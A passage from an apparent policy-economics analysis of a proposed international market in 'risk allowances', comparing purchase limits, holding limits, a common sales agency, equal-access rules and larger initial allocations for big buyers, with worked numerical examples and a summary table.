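A purchase limit caps the share of an auction that one bidder can win. In California, the limit is 25 percent for companies that must cover their own emissions and 4 percent for everyone else, such as financial traders. Companies under common control share one limit. RGGI has long used a limit of 25 percent, and its *Auction Notice* (2024) also accounts for corporate links between bidders.

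A holding limit caps how many allowances a company may own at one time, whether it bought them at auction or elsewhere. Under California's long-standing formula, the limit is 10 percent of the first 25 million allowances issued for a year plus 2.5 percent of the rest. If the governments issued 300 million, a company could hold about 9.4 million, or 3 percent, plus an exempt amount linked to its own emissions. The regulator can take any excess allowances and auction them.

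These limits are meant to stop a company from buying up the supply and charging everyone else more. The closest danger in the market for risk allowances is that one power buys allowances to keep them from the other. With an American denial value of 29, China gets none. If the United States could buy no more than 49.3 of the 59 allowances, China would still get its 9.7, but the price would fall from 66 to 46.7 and the sellers would lose 1,141.

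A limit on buying lowers the price whenever it stops somebody from buying an allowance they want. Ellerman and Sue Wing showed this for import ceilings under Kyoto. If negotiators applied the 25 percent limit in the one-buyer case, the United States could buy only 14.75 allowances. The sellers would be left with 44.25 they could not sell, and the price would collapse. Even the United States would gain less than under competition, 1,307 instead of 1,740.5.

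A 25 percent limit makes sense only if there are at least four buyers. With two buyers and a limit of 50 percent, each would get 29.5 allowances. China would buy that many only at a price of 7, so the sellers would receive 413 instead of 2,753. With two buyers, any limit below about 84 percent would lower the price. California recognised that large users need to buy more, and in its first auctions it let electric utilities buy up to 40 percent of the allowances and other polluters only 15 percent, according to *Auction purchase limit definition*.

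A holding limit with a generous exemption for a state's own use does less damage because it restricts only hoarding. It would stop a government from buying up allowances just to keep them from its rival. The government could still get around the limit by subsidising its developers until they used the extra allowances, which would be worse for safety than hoarding.

Both kinds of limit would also have to apply according to who controls a buyer instead of where it is located. Otherwise an American company could buy through a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi once the United States had reached its limit.

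### A common sales agency

A reserve price in the treaty needs the buyers' consent, but the sellers can set one themselves if they sell through a common agency. Each selling state would transfer its idle allowances to the agency for the year and receive a share of the income. Members would then have no idle allowances left to sell on the side, so the agency would not have to rely on trust as an ordinary cartel does.

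The agency would also bargain for all its members at once. With one buyer, a joint negotiation brings in about 1,962, compared with 1,092 if 59 states negotiate separately. The agency could also make the sellers more patient. If it could borrow against future sales as cheaply as the United States borrows, it could pay its members in advance, hold out as long as the United States could, and get the full 1,962 instead of the 981 that impatient sellers would accept.

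Joint sales companies have worked for years in other markets. The potash producers Uralkali in Russia and Belaruskali in Belarus sold most of their exports through a shared company until July 2013, when Uralkali left, complaining that its partner had been selling outside the arrangement. China, which coordinates its potash purchases, had agreed to pay $400 a tonne at the start of 2013 and paid $305 a year later. Excess mining capacity probably explains part of the fall, but the episode suggests that the shared company had kept the price up and that one quarrel could end the arrangement. The potash company had only two members, while one selling risk allowances would have dozens.

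India would still have the most to gain by leaving. The agency could require several years' notice to stop members from leaving mid-negotiation, but a government determined to leave could ignore the requirement.

The agency might also act like the cartel and withhold 11 allowances to raise the price from 37 to 48. Its charter could forbid this by requiring it to offer every allowance at a published price each year. The members would lose only 121, and the United States would find the agency much easier to accept.

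### Equal access

If some of a common agency's allowances came from Iran, American sanctions law might forbid anyone to pay for any of them. An equal-access rule would prevent this. Every party would have to accept every valid allowance, and no party could punish another for selling to a buyer it disliked.

Protecting third countries from punishment is the much more valuable half of this rule, because it would keep India and most other sellers able to sell to both buyers. The other half, forcing the United States to accept allowances from embargoed states, would help sellers of at most 9 of the 59 idle allowances in the running example. Those 9 are worth about 420 at the competitive price in the two-buyer case, and their owners lose that money only if China pushes down the price it pays them.

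World trade law has a similar rule. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally give every other member the best terms that they give to any country. But a government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. The United States used this exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. When a WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in December 2022, the United States rejected the ruling and kept them.

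Risk allowances are much more obviously connected to security than steel is, so the great powers would almost certainly demand the same exception and use it more often. The United States would have to give up secondary sanctions, which it used heavily in 2026, in a market where its main rival wants to buy. China has objected to those sanctions for years and would probably welcome that part of the rule, but it would have to stop using export licences to choose its customers.

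A narrower rule might have a better chance. It would let a government refuse to buy from a state it has sanctioned, but not penalise anyone else for trading with that state. The agency could keep the sanctioned state's share of the income in a restricted account. However, even a perfect equal-access rule would not oblige anyone to bid, so it would not stop two buyers from both limiting their imports.

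### More allowances for the large users

The remaining option is to change the initial division to meet Hahn's condition, which in the one-buyer case means giving the United States 63 of the 100 allowances. Negotiators could find that number without knowing what allowances are worth to American developers, by subtracting the 17 that China uses and the 20 that the rest of the world uses from 100.

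The conflict with equal shares is exact. If a buyer receives *a* allowances and uses *e* at the competitive price *p*, the sellers should earn

*p* × (*e* − *a*).

A dominant buyer's incentive to push the price down comes from the same purchases that provide the sellers' income, *e* − *a*. It disappears only when *e* − *a* is zero, and then the sellers earn nothing. If the United States receives 4 allowances, the sellers are owed 2,183, but a dominant buyer can avoid paying it. If it receives 63, the buyer has no power over the price and owes nothing.

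A compromise between the two does not help much. When the sellers' allowances are idle, the United States can buy them for almost nothing whether it starts with 4 or 62, so each extra allowance it receives at the start is a gift. In the version where the sellers have some use for their allowances, their income rises as the United States starts with more, but peaks at about 114 when the United States starts with about 60. With equal shares and a competitive price, they would earn 1,760.

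Equal shares can therefore produce fair payments only if another rule keeps the United States from using the market power they give it. A reserve price does this without changing the division. Alternatively, the United States could receive its 63 allowances for a fixed fee of 2,183, which the other states would share. It would then have no reason to influence the price, because it would have nothing left to buy. But somebody would still have to set the fee without knowing what the allowances were worth, and the United States would bargain as hard over the fee as it would have over the price.

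| Rule | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve price | Buyers push the price towards zero | Nobody outside the buying countries knows the right level |
| Consignment auction | Buyers pay weak sellers less than others | A lone bidder pays almost nothing unless there is a floor |
| Montero's auction | Large buyers understate what they want | Sellers earn little without several strong bidders |
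| Purchase limit | One power buys up the supply to shut out its rival | Lowers the price whenever it stops a purchase |
| Holding limit | A power hoards allowances it doesn't use | A government can subsidise extra use instead |
| Common sales agency | Sellers undercut each other | India or another large member may leave |
| Equal access | Captive sellers have only one possible customer | The great powers would insist on a security exception |
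| More allowances for large users | A large buyer gains from a low price | Removes the payments that equal shares were meant to bring |
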